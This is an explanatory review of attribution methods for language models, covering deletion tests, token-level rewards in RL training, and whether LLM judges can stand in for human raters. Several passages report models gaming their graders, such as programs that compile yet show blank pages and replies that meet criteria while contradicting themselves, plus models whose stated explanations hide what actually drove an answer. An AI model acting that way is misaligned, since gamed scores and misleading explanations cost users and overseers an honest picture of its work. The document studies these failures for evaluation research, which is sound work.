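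Masked training helps only people who use a model trained that way. A method called F-Fidelity fine-tunes an existing model on damaged inputs, but this creates a slightly different model, and Basu and Chakraborty object that the company needs to know about the model it has deployed. Masked training of the generator also wouldn't prepare a separate grader for replies with missing words.

The objection is weaker when whole instructions or sentences are removed. Removing "keep replies short" from a system prompt still leaves an ordinary system prompt, and removing the opening sentence of a reply usually leaves a normal reply. The company can avoid most of the problem by testing units of that size.

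### Tests that favour similar methods

A deletion test is itself a way of measuring importance. If the tester deletes only one token, the drop in the target is that token's leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out is bound to do well. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this to make any of three methods win. They explained a sentiment classifier with leave-one-out; with Marg, which averages over likely replacement words; and with HEDGE, which replaces the surrounding words with padding. In each column of the table, higher is better:

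| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods. That is right if the aim is to find which method best describes the model's reasoning, since nobody knows which change to the text is the correct one. The conclusion is too strong for a company that plans to delete an instruction. The company wants to predict the effect of that deletion, so a method that does this well is useful, even if it closely resembles the test.

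Comparing the scores with human intuition does not avoid the problem, because a model may not use the words a person would. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and when they removed the questions, it still gave the same answer 64 per cent of the time. A person would call the question essential, but a faithful explanation of this model would often give it little importance. Basu and Chakraborty also compared importance scores with the words people had marked as reasons, and found no detectable correlation between how well the two agreed and win rate.

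### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies tests whether importance scores predict changes in the average grade of open-ended replies. Their targets are mostly token probabilities or class labels. Hackmann and colleagues came closer with their planted suffixes but generated only three completions per prompt.

A better experiment would add instructions whose effects are almost known in advance. The researchers could add "end with the booking office's phone number" and have a program give one point to every reply that does so. If the model always obeys and never gives the number otherwise, deleting the instruction must lower the mean score by one point. They could also add an irrelevant fact, which should have no effect when deleted. Another test could include the same instruction in two different wordings, so that deleting either one would have no effect but deleting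 both would lower the mean score by one point. A rule like "never promise a refund" would test whether a method detects instructions that already work.

The researchers would calculate importance scores from one set of replies, then delete the instructions and measure the effects on fresh replies. If they used the same replies for both, the same chance differences would affect the scores and the measured effects, making the scores look more accurate than they are. Each method should also get the same amount of compute, since the main argument for gradients is that they need little of it. Afterwards, the experiment could use a reward model or judge as the grader and measure the planted instructions' effects in large batches.

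With too few replies, even a perfect method would look poor. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt, n the number of replies for each shortened prompt, and τ the standard deviation of the instructions' true effects. The highest correlation a method can expect with the measured effects is about

√( τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) )

If τ is 0.3σ, this is 0.80 with 20 replies per prompt and 0.97 with 200. Noise in the mean score of the full prompt doesn't matter here, because it shifts every measured effect by the same amount.

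Until someone runs such an experiment, the company can use gradients to choose which instructions to test, but before permanently removing an instruction, it should grade new replies generated without it. It should also test its safety rules directly, regardless of their gradients.

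## What training on attributed rewards shows

The second dispute is whether importance scores for the tokens of a response contain useful information about why it got its grade. Researchers can test this by using the scores in reinforcement learning. Normally, a model writes responses, a grader gives each one a single grade, and an algorithm makes the better responses more likely. Researchers can instead split each grade among the tokens by importance, then see whether the model learns faster or ends up writing better responses.

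People who find an improvement often take it as evidence that the importance scores were highest for the right words. Sceptics answer that splitting one large reward into many small ones may make learning easier, however the reward is divided.

### How training uses a reward for each token

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write several replies to the same prompt. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the reply gets that same advantage, and a positive advantage makes the token more likely. If the travel company trains its assistant this way, a helpful reply that opens with "What a wonderful question!" makes that opening more likely too. The model needs many other replies to learn that the opening lowers the score.

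If the tokens have separate rewards r₁ … r_T, most algorithms credit token t with the rewards from its own position onwards:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A reward for one token therefore also credits every token before it. If the whole score is assigned to the last token, every token gets full credit, as in ordinary GRPO. PPO, an older algorithm, also trains a second network to predict Rₜ and credits a token when Rₜ is higher than predicted.

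### Attention weights and Shapley values

The approach began with *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposed attention-based credit (ABC) for training with PPO. Each token's reward is the reply's score times αₜ, the share of attention the token gets in the reward model's last layer when the model produces the score. These weights take almost no extra computation because the reward model has already calculated them. But attention is never negative, so if the score is positive, even the worst sentence in the reply gets a positive reward.

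*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reply into tokens, phrases or sentences, blanks out different combinations of them, and has the reward model score what remains. Each segment's Shapley value, which can be negative, becomes a reward at the segment's last token. To save time, *SCAR* groups neighbouring segments and, when valuing one segment, removes the other groups only as a whole. Scoring phrases instead of single tokens cut the time for 1,000 training steps on summaries from 48 GPU hours to 7. The reward model must still score texts with gaps, which were rare in its training data.

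Both studies trained models to write positive film reviews, summarize Reddit posts and answer requests helpfully. None of these tasks has a correct answer. Both also tested an even split, in which every token gets the same share of the score:

| Task and study | One reward at the end | Even split | Split by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Film reviews, Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
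| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Summaries, Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Helpful answers, Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The last column shows ABC for Chan and colleagues and Shapley values for Cao and colleagues. The numbers are scores from the reward model, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The split by importance did best in every row, but for helpful answers in the first study, the even split produced 0.66 points of the 0.77-point gain without any information about which words mattered.

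In the second study, the even split produced worse helpful answers than a single reward did, but better film reviews, reversing both of the earlier results. This is surprising because Cao and colleagues reused the earlier study's code for both tasks. The difference may be partly because Chan and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole of training, while Cao and colleagues tested the finished models. The conflicting results make it hard to say how much a denser reward helps by itself.

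In a more informative control on the film reviews, Chan and colleagues split the score using the generator's attention instead of the reward model's. These weights are uneven, like ABC's, but don't come from the reward model. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with a single reward, and clearly worse than one trained with ABC. This is some evidence that the reward model's attention reflects which words affect its score, at least when a small model (GPT-2) writes short reviews.

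The even split was more useful for longer reviews. When Chan and colleagues increased the length from 20–30 tokens to as many as 140–160, training with a single reward became unstable and often failed, while all the split rewards, including the even one, remained stable. Comparing an attribution method only with a single reward is therefore a poor test of the attribution when replies are long.

Judging models also picked the new methods' outputs more often than those of models trained on a single reward. ABC's helpful answers won 69 per cent of these comparisons. The Shapley method won 56 per cent for helpful answers and 61 per cent for summaries. Neither study reports such a comparison with the even split.

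### Why the best policy stays the same

Cao and colleagues prove that splitting the reward by Shapley values does not change which policy is optimal, where a policy is the model's rule for choosing tokens. The proof is short. The token rewards for a reply y add up to its original score:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = r(x, y)

The total reward for every possible reply is therefore unchanged, so each policy has the same average total under both rewards. The same policies are therefore optimal under both.

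This proof relies only on the fact that Shapley values add up to the total score, which is also true of an even split or a random one. The theorem addresses the worry that the new rewards will change the goal of training, but it can't show that the rewards went to the right words.

Chan and colleagues prove a similar result for ABC and conclude that it may not greatly improve final performance. Real training never searches all possible policies, so a split reward can still lead to a better result, or to the same result sooner. But either gain would come from a better search, and a less accurate attribution might produce it too.

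The theorem also concerns the total reward, while the algorithm credits each token only with later rewards. Dropping earlier rewards is harmless if later tokens can't affect them. But Shapley values depend on the finished reply, so a later sentence can change an earlier sentence's reward.

Suppose again that sentences P and Q each answer the customer's question, and that the grader adds 4 points if the reply contains at least one of them. If it contains only P, P gets all 4 points. If the model then adds Q, the grade stays the same, but P and Q now get 2 points each. The algorithm counts the 2 points Q gained but not the 2 that P lost, because P came earlier. Training would therefore encourage the model to answer twice, even though the Shapley values are correct.

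### Letting training choose the importance scores

If no method is clearly best, one could choose among them by their training results. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate importance scores for a reward model with SHAP, LIME and attention, and convert each set into positive shares that add up to 1. Each token's reward is a weighted mix of these shares and the original reward.

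Bayesian optimization sets the weights. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to predict the validation reward for untried weights, and chooses the next weights based on these predictions. Koo and colleagues ran 25 short training trials, then continued training from the best one.

On the helpful-answers task, ordinary training reached an average reward of 5.94. SHAP alone reached 5.91, LIME alone 5.86, and attention alone 6.24. An optimized mix of SHAP and LIME did best, at 6.58. A judging model chose the model trained with this mix over the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary training. On a second dataset of general instructions, the same mix raised the reward from 4.35 to 4.51.

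Adding attention to this mix lowered the reward on the helpful-answers task from 6.58 to 5.74. The search could have avoided this loss by giving attention a weight of zero, and Koo and colleagues suggest that 25 trials were too few to explore so many combinations. The optimized versions also had an advantage unrelated to attribution, because they started from the best of 25 trials. Random importance scores might have benefited from the same selection, but the study includes neither random scores nor an even split.

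### Gradients of a judge's verdict

Zhang and colleagues use the gradient of the judge's verdict in a training method called Grad2Reward. For each criterion the reply meets, they divide the criterion's points among the tokens in proportion to

αₜ = exp(bₜ/τ) / Σ exp(bₖ/τ), summed over all tokens k in the reply

where bₜ is the token's gradient-times-input score and τ controls how strongly the points concentrate on the highest scores. The judge is a copy of the generator from before training.

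The tasks were medical and research questions without a single correct answer. On ResearchQA, one of the datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.3 before training, 65.9 after ordinary GRPO and 68.9 after Grad2Reward. RuscaRL, which gives the whole reply one reward but uses the grading criteria to guide what the model tries during training, reached 67.0. With a different grading model, the scores were 63.0 for GRPO, 64.3 for RuscaRL and 65.0 for Grad2Reward. Across three generators, four datasets and two grading models, Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons and RuscaRL in 20.

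These results are consistent, but the token rewards differ from the importance scores. The formula for αₜ never gives a token a negative share. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and −2, and τ is 1, their shares are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The third token counted against the verdict but still gets a small reward. A failed criterion produces no token rewards, so the rewards don't identify the words that caused the failure. Grad2Reward can penalize words only when a criterion describes something undesirable and carries negative points.

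Some tokens do get negative credit at the next step, but this depends on their position. Grad2Reward adds up the rewards from each token onwards, then subtracts the average of these totals over all tokens in the group. Suppose a group has two replies of four tokens each, one that earns 1 point, split evenly between its tokens, and one that earns nothing. The tokens of the first reply have totals of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the average over all eight tokens is about 0.31. The last token of the first reply gets a negative advantage of about 0.06, before scaling, only because it comes last. If that token instead had 70 per cent of the importance and the others 10 per cent each, the totals would be 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the most important token would get the least credit in its reply.

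Zhang and colleagues did not test an even or random split, but they did try replacing each token's score with the length of its gradient, which ignores direction. They used two measures of length, L1 (the sum of the absolute values) and L2 (the ordinary length). The generator was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Ordinary GRPO | Gradient length, L1 | Gradient length, L2 | Gradient times input |
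|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 39.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| RaR-Medicine | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| ResearchQA | 53.1 | 55.6 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| RaR-Science | 41.6 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 43.5 |

The GRPO scores here come from the paper's main results. The GRPO row in the paper's own version of this comparison repeats the untrained model's scores, which makes every gradient method look much better than GRPO. With the right scores, gradient length did worse than GRPO on two datasets, even though it also gives every token a reward.

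This correction weakens the paper's claim that dense rewards always help, but it strengthens the case for attribution. If any dense reward worked, gradient length should have beaten GRPO everywhere, and it did not. The evidence is still mixed, since gradient length did as well as gradient times input on ResearchQA. The two kinds of score also differ in size, so the same τ may concentrate the reward on fewer tokens for one than for the other, which could itself affect training.

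The judge's ability made little difference. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the scores by at most 1.4 points. The small judge may already have been good enough, or the training may not depend much on exactly which tokens get the reward.

### Step rewards for mathematics

The clearest test of splitting a reward comes from tasks with checkable answers. One example is the mathematics training in which Wu and colleagues compared null inputs. Their method, P2T (for "process to token"), starts from each token's estimated influence Iᵢ on the score for a reasoning step, Rₛ, and gives the token a reward of

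Rₛ · (1 + ηwᵢ), where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σ |Iⱼ|, summed over the tokens j in that step

η is 0.5 by default. P2T adds this reward directly to the token's advantage, without adding later rewards, so the position effect in Grad2Reward doesn't arise.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.0 per cent after training without step rewards and 53.8 per cent after training with P2T. These scores measure correct answers, so they don't depend on a judge's taste. Equal rewards within each step account for 2.6 points of the 5.8-point gain, and splitting the rewards by influence accounts for the other 3.2. The 3.2 points are more informative because the two ways of dividing rewards were compared using the same process reward model, data and step scores. This part of the gain disappeared when the end-of-turn marker was the null input, as one would expect if the accuracy of the attribution matters.

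But the formula uses the absolute value of the influence, so a word that raised a good step's score by 0.3 gets the same extra reward as one that lowered it by 0.3. When Wu and colleagues kept the sign, so that the harmful word would lose reward, accuracy fell from 53.8 to 52.6. They suggest that the positive and negative amounts within a step were out of balance. Whatever the reason, the scores that led to higher accuracy don't distinguish helpful words from harmful ones, so better training results don't always mean better attribution.

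The gain is also surprisingly large for such a small bonus. In a step of 50 tokens, the average share wᵢ is 0.02, so the average bonus is 1 per cent of the step's reward. A token with ten times the average influence gets 10 per cent. Yet raising η from 0 to 0.25 added at least 2.6 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 changed the result by no more than 0.6 points. A few very influential tokens may explain this, but so might variation between training runs, and Wu and colleagues give no range over repeated runs.

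On another set of mathematics and programming tasks, P2T averaged 40.7 per cent, compared with 33.5 for GRPO and 38.4 for the better of two other token-reward methods. P2T is therefore promising for training on these tasks, but the gains may not carry over to the company's replies, which have nothing like a mathematical step that a reward model can mark as right or wrong.

### Asking the judge which lines cost points

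A judge can also identify the harmful parts directly. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write small web applications and had a Claude model pick the three most harmful lines in each program. It penalized those lines, along with any errors found by a compiler and a style checker, and spread each penalty over the lines up to three away from the problem. The tokens also received a score for the whole program.

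By step 40 of training with the new method, more than 80 per cent of the programs written by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model compiled, while the rate under ordinary GRPO stayed near zero until step 75. A different Claude model judged the applications' appearance, which cannot be checked the way compilation can. It compared screenshots of the finished applications and preferred the new method's 62 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the stage of training.

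Much of the faster learning probably comes from the compiler, which identifies the lines with errors without any attribution. The experiment does not separate the compiler's effect from that of the judge's three lines. For competition mathematics, where the judge marked each reasoning step, the share of correct answers rose from 6.6 to 9.6 per cent. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

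Yang and colleagues argue that rewards like these penalties only have to be bounded, stable and positively correlated with success, and do not claim that the penalties show each token's true contribution. Their standard is reasonable for training, but an explanation of a grade has to meet a higher one.

### Higher scores and better text

Most of the gains on open-ended tasks are in the score the model was trained to raise, or in a similar one. Grad2Reward's test graders were different models from the training judge, but they checked the same kinds of criteria. Using different models rules out some tricks that work on only one judge, but replies could still meet the criteria and be bad in other ways.

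One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples shows the risk that a reply covers more of a list of topics and still contradicts itself. A traveller who doesn't yet know the destination asks which malaria drug to take. Zhang and colleagues praise the trained model's reply as systematic and accurate. But the reply first states that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two parasites it names as the main causes of malaria, and then describes chloroquine as effective against most strains.

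In a more extreme case, Yang and colleagues rewarded only compilation and clean style. About 74 per cent of the programs compiled, but many of them displayed a blank page. Better attribution would not have helped, because the score did not measure whether the programs did what the user wanted.

This table shows which studies used tasks with checkable answers and which tested an even split:

| Method | Tasks without a correct answer | Checkable tasks | Even split tested? |
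|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Reviews, summaries, helpful answers | None | Yes |
| SCAR | Reviews, summaries, helpful answers | None | Yes |
| Bayesian optimization | Helpful answers, general instructions | None | No |
| Grad2Reward | Medical and research questions | Mathematics, science questions | No |
| P2T | None | Mathematics, programming, questions about images | Within each step |
| BoT-GRPO | Appearance of web applications | Compilation, mathematics | No |

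None of the six studies reports a test with random weights. Grad2Reward's results on tasks with checkable answers add little evidence. On the science questions, it scored 26.1 per cent, compared with 24.7 for GRPO and about 25 for guessing. On mathematics, it did better than most methods with learned step rewards, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with an undivided or evenly split reward.

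### Controls for attribution quality

The most useful missing control is to keep the weights but assign them to the wrong tokens. The researchers could shuffle a reply's weights, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps their total and concentration the same. Shuffling also moves reward to earlier or later positions, so a second version should use the weights from another reply of the same length. If the model learns just as fast with the other reply's weights, the original attribution was not the reason for the gain. The researchers could also reverse the order, giving the largest weight to the least important token.

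Each version needs several training runs. It also needs its own learning rate, because splitting a reward changes the size of the updates. Readers should then compare the replies without knowing which model wrote each one.

A stronger experiment would again use a program as the grader, which could add one point for the booking office's phone number and subtract one for "What a wonderful question!" The researchers could train one model on the true contribution of each phrase, one on each attribution method's estimates, and one on shuffled contributions. They should also measure how well each method predicts the grade after a phrase is deleted. If the methods that predict these grades best also produce the best models, training gains would be reasonable evidence of faithful attribution.

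A faithful attribution can be unsuitable for training. The mistranslation "cat" had the largest Shapley value in its sentence because it was better than a gap, but training has to compare it with the other words the model could have written there. Neither a good nor a poor training result proves whether an attribution was right.

The travel company can use a split reward if people prefer the replies of the model trained on it. If the company also wants to tell its staff which sentences lost points, it should delete those sentences from some replies and have the shortened replies graded again.

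## Whether an automatic score can stand in for human judgment

When the company removes a sentence from a reply and has the reply graded again, it learns how the removal changes the automatic grade, but a customer might react differently. The third dispute is about how much that matters. People who rely on automatic scores point out that an automatic grader can grade thousands of replies overnight for little money and gives the same reply nearly the same grade each time. People who insist on human raters answer that the grader's errors carry over into the importance scores, however many replies it grades.

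### How a metric's errors reach the importance scores

Let M be the automatic score and H the mean rating that people would give. The metric's error is M − H, so M is the sum of H and that error. If A stands for the importance of one part of the text, then

A(M) = A(H) + A(M − H)

The equation is exact for leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients because these methods are linear, meaning the importance for a sum of two targets is the sum of the importances for each. All three terms must use the same method and null input, and for the gradient methods H must also be a smooth function of the embeddings. The equation fails for methods that take absolute values or turn the importance scores into positive shares.

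Suppose a prompt asks for an answer "in detail", and removing those two words lowers the mean human rating by 0.1 and shortens replies by 150 words on average. Suppose also that the automatic score equals the human rating plus 0.4 points per 100 words. Removing the phrase then lowers the mean automatic score by 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. This drop is the phrase's leave-one-out importance, and 0.6 of it is error from the length bonus. Grading more replies doesn't remove that error, because the estimate converges to 0.7 instead of 0.1.

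The error can also reverse the sign of an instruction's score. If "keep replies short" removes 150 words and raises the human rating by 0.2, but the metric subtracts 0.6 for the missing words, the instruction scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the company deletes an instruction that its customers like.

An error in the automatic score affects the comparison only if it changes when the instruction does, because an error that is the same for every reply cancels when the company subtracts one mean score from another.

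A metric can correlate highly with human ratings and still give a phrase the wrong credit. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and reply length has a standard deviation of 100 words and is unrelated to the ratings. Length then adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the metric's correlation with human ratings is 1/√(1 + 0.4²), or about 0.93. That would be an excellent result for a metric, yet six-sevenths of the credit it gives to "in detail" is error. The correlation is high because replies differ in quality for many reasons and the metric scores nearly all of them correctly, but "in detail" mostly changes length, the one thing the metric scores wrongly.

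### How often automatic scores agree with people

Studies usually report how often a judge picks the same reply as people do. Some of that agreement is luck, so many also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, as Norman and colleagues suggest it does, because 85 per cent agreement at their chance level of one-third would mean a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa probably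 includes them. If so, the judges did much worse when two answers were about equally good, as they usually are when the company removes one instruction of 20.

The same judges also took JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The kappas for four of them were:

| Judge | MT-Bench (preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
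| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Newer models were much better than older ones at spotting the correct answer but hardly better at matching people's preferences. Disagreement among the people may limit how closely a model can match their preferences. Norman and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, and this may have lowered those models' scores.

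Agreement can be even lower when the judgment is only a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, with no obvious errors and no large differences in length within a pair. Trained annotators had scored the texts for qualities such as originality and style. On average, four ordinary reward models picked the annotators' favourite 52.7 per cent of the time and 14 LLM judges 53.9 per cent, both little better than chance. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese, but two others of that type reached only 50 to 63 per cent. The average for the ordinary reward models is uncertain because two of them have identical results in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying mistake.

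*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found better results on 2,480 comparisons of stories from Reddit. The best off-the-shelf judge agreed with readers 73 per cent of the time, and reward models trained on 43,827 similar comparisons agreed 78 per cent of the time. A company with plenty of its own ratings might therefore do better to train a grader on them than to use an off-the-shelf judge.

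Adding more LLM judges helps less than adding more people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared each of 100 pairs of research plans. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority 75.3 per cent of the time (κ = 0.44), while the majority vote of three LLM judges agreed 69.2 per cent of the time (κ = 0.30). *HoWToBench* (2026) suggests that this is because LLM judges share errors, which don't average out. Its judges' scores for pieces of writing all had correlations above 0.5 with one another, but the scores from GLM-4 and GPT-4o correlated very poorly with those of human experts.

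An automatic judge can agree with the consensus of several raters more than the raters agree with each other, because the consensus is less noisy than any one rater. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) uses the common defence that agreement between people is the upper limit for a judge. It found that a judge matched three raters about as well as they matched one another, with lower agreement for both on open-ended tasks. However, it compared the raters in pairs and the judge with the consensus of all three. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.5 because each adds independent noise to a shared opinion. A judge that tracked the shared opinion perfectly would correlate at 0.87 with the average of three such raters, so a judge that reached only 0.5 would be well below the limit, even though it matched the raters' agreement with each other.

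### Length, flattery and other biases

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the error term. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote each exaggerated answer into a plain one, so that both texts in a pair had been through the rewriter. Reward models and LLM judges chose between the two texts, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

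The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. Some of this is noise, because a majority of three people is unreliable, but noise can't explain the difference in direction. On average, more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a reward model. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Such a judge would probably give "be friendly" credit for "What a wonderful question!", even if customers were indifferent to it.

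A strong preference is not always an error. The reward models chose lists over prose 89.5 per cent of the time but disagreed with people in only about 15 per cent of these pairs, because people liked the lists too.

The direction of a bias can differ between graders. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, then with a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length. The error for "in detail" could therefore be positive with one grader and negative with another, so the company can't subtract a standard amount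 for length.

All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly over ones that began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A grader with this bias would undervalue an instruction to admit uncertainty.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. This is some evidence that newer judges have less length bias, but they used a single grading prompt and warn against generalizing. Their measure also doesn't compare the verdicts with human preferences. If people preferred the longer answers in this data, a judge that ignored length would undervalue the words "in detail".

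The order of the answers affected some judges' verdicts. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. It also repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, which shows that repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, but there is no equally simple fix for biases involving length or flattery.

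Training a reward model to ignore length can make other biases worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the features the model is most likely to favour instead. It also cites evidence that human preferences are skewed towards length. An LLM annotator that followed a rule to prefer longer replies matched about 57 per cent of people's choices in two large datasets. On the human-judgment view, a mild preference for longer replies is part of H and not an error, unless the customers who read those replies would disagree with the raters.

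LLM judges can also favour text written by language models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and LLM scores for stories written by people and by models. The scores differed significantly on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and the LLM judge favoured the models' stories without being told who wrote them. On some dimensions, it gave every model-written story the same score. Attributing such a score to the words of the prompt would give each word an importance of zero.

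### Using attribution to audit the metric

Biases like these can also be a reason to use attribution, because the company can see from the importance scores for M what its grader rewards. If "in detail" gets 0.7 and "never promise a refund" gets 0.1, the company will probably look into why.

Jiang and colleagues built such an audit from their rewritten replies, known as contrastive explanations. They counted how often changing each attribute flipped a reward model's preference. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on data about harmful content, and harmlessness was among the attributes that most affected its preferences in conversations about such content, which supports the method.

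The rewrites also exposed errors that anyone could recognize without a panel of raters. In one comparison, the better reply declined to help someone bet on dog fights. Making that reply disrespectful to the user raised its reward, and so did adding incorrect information. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, also gave higher rewards to disrespectful rewrites.

For the longest replies, about 800 words, the method found a flip from both sides of the comparison only 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4o may also change more than the attribute it was told to change. The main limitation for the company is that the method describes only M. Whether 0.7 is too much for "in detail" depends on H, so an audit of less obvious preferences needs human votes on the rewritten replies, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

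People can't detect every fault either. Many replies include an explanation of how the model reached its answer, and Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that neither a reward model nor a human judge can tell from the text alone whether the explanation is true. They asked a Llama model to choose "his" or "her" for sentences about, for example, a client and a toolmaker, and told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. They replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person" to see whether it had influenced the answer.

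When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent. The difference from the neutral wording grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, so the profession had more influence. But the share of explanations that acknowledged using the profession rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent. A second test, on mathematics problems with solutions in the prompt, was less clear. The influence of the solutions fell slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, although explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

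Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model information about whether changing the prompt in this way had changed the answer, and misleading explanations became less common. Attribution gave the reward model a fact that was missing from the text. Suppose the travel assistant recommends a flight "because it is the cheapest", while its prompt contains a line favouring a partner airline. A customer can't see the conflict, but the company can delete that line and check whether the recommendation changes.

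### Correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings

The company can have an automatic judge grade many replies, have people rate a small random sample of them, and use the sample to measure the judge's average error. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains the reasoning, which is to accept that the judge is biased and correct for the bias statistically.

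Suppose the mean automatic score is 7.7 with "in detail" and 7.0 without it. In the samples that people rated, their ratings averaged 0.9 below the automatic scores with the phrase and 0.3 below without it. Subtracting these gaps gives corrected means of 6.8 and 6.7, so the phrase raises the corrected mean by 0.1.

The company has to collect human ratings for both versions of the prompt. If it measured the error only on the original prompt, it would subtract 0.9 from both means, and the difference would still be 0.7.

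A related technique, control variates, adjusts how much weight the automatic score gets. If people rate m replies, the estimate is

mean of H over the m replies − α · (mean of M over the m replies − mean of M over all replies)

The bracket measures whether the sampled replies are, by chance, better or worse than usual according to the metric. Setting α to 1 gives the simple correction above. The best value of α is the covariance of H and M divided by the variance of M. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) shows that this value reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times what it was, where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic scores. With the metric, (1 − ρ²)n human ratings then give as precise an estimate as n ratings without it.

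With a correlation of 0.7, 1 − ρ² is 0.51, so the company would need about 90 ratings per condition instead of 175, and about 1,890 in total for 21 prompts instead of 3,675. This assumes a very large number of automatic scores. With 1,000 per prompt, the company would need about 98 ratings per condition. If H and M have the same variance, setting α to 1 raises the original figure of 90 to 105, and with a correlation below 0.5 it would give a less precise estimate than the human ratings alone.

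A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Zhou and colleagues measured savings in human ratings of up to 12.2 per cent with off-the-shelf graders and 24.8 per cent with graders fine-tuned on existing human ratings. These reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50, and would cut 175 ratings to 154 and 132. They estimated how often one model's answers beat another's, so the reductions could differ for ratings of single replies. The relevant correlation is among replies to the same version of the prompt, and it will often be lower than a published figure for texts of widely varying quality.

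If the grader answers a yes-or-no question, the company can instead correct for the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader passes 90 per cent of the replies that people find helpful and 30 per cent of the others. If 66 per cent of all replies pass, the true share of helpful ones is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60 per cent. This correction also fails if the error rates change with the prompt and the company measured them only once. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise.

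### When the company could stop using raters

To stop using raters altogether, the company would need evidence that the metric's error stays nearly the same when the prompt changes. It could get this by measuring the effects of varied edits using both human ratings and the metric, then comparing the two results for each edit. The edits should include some that change length, tone and formatting, where errors are most likely.

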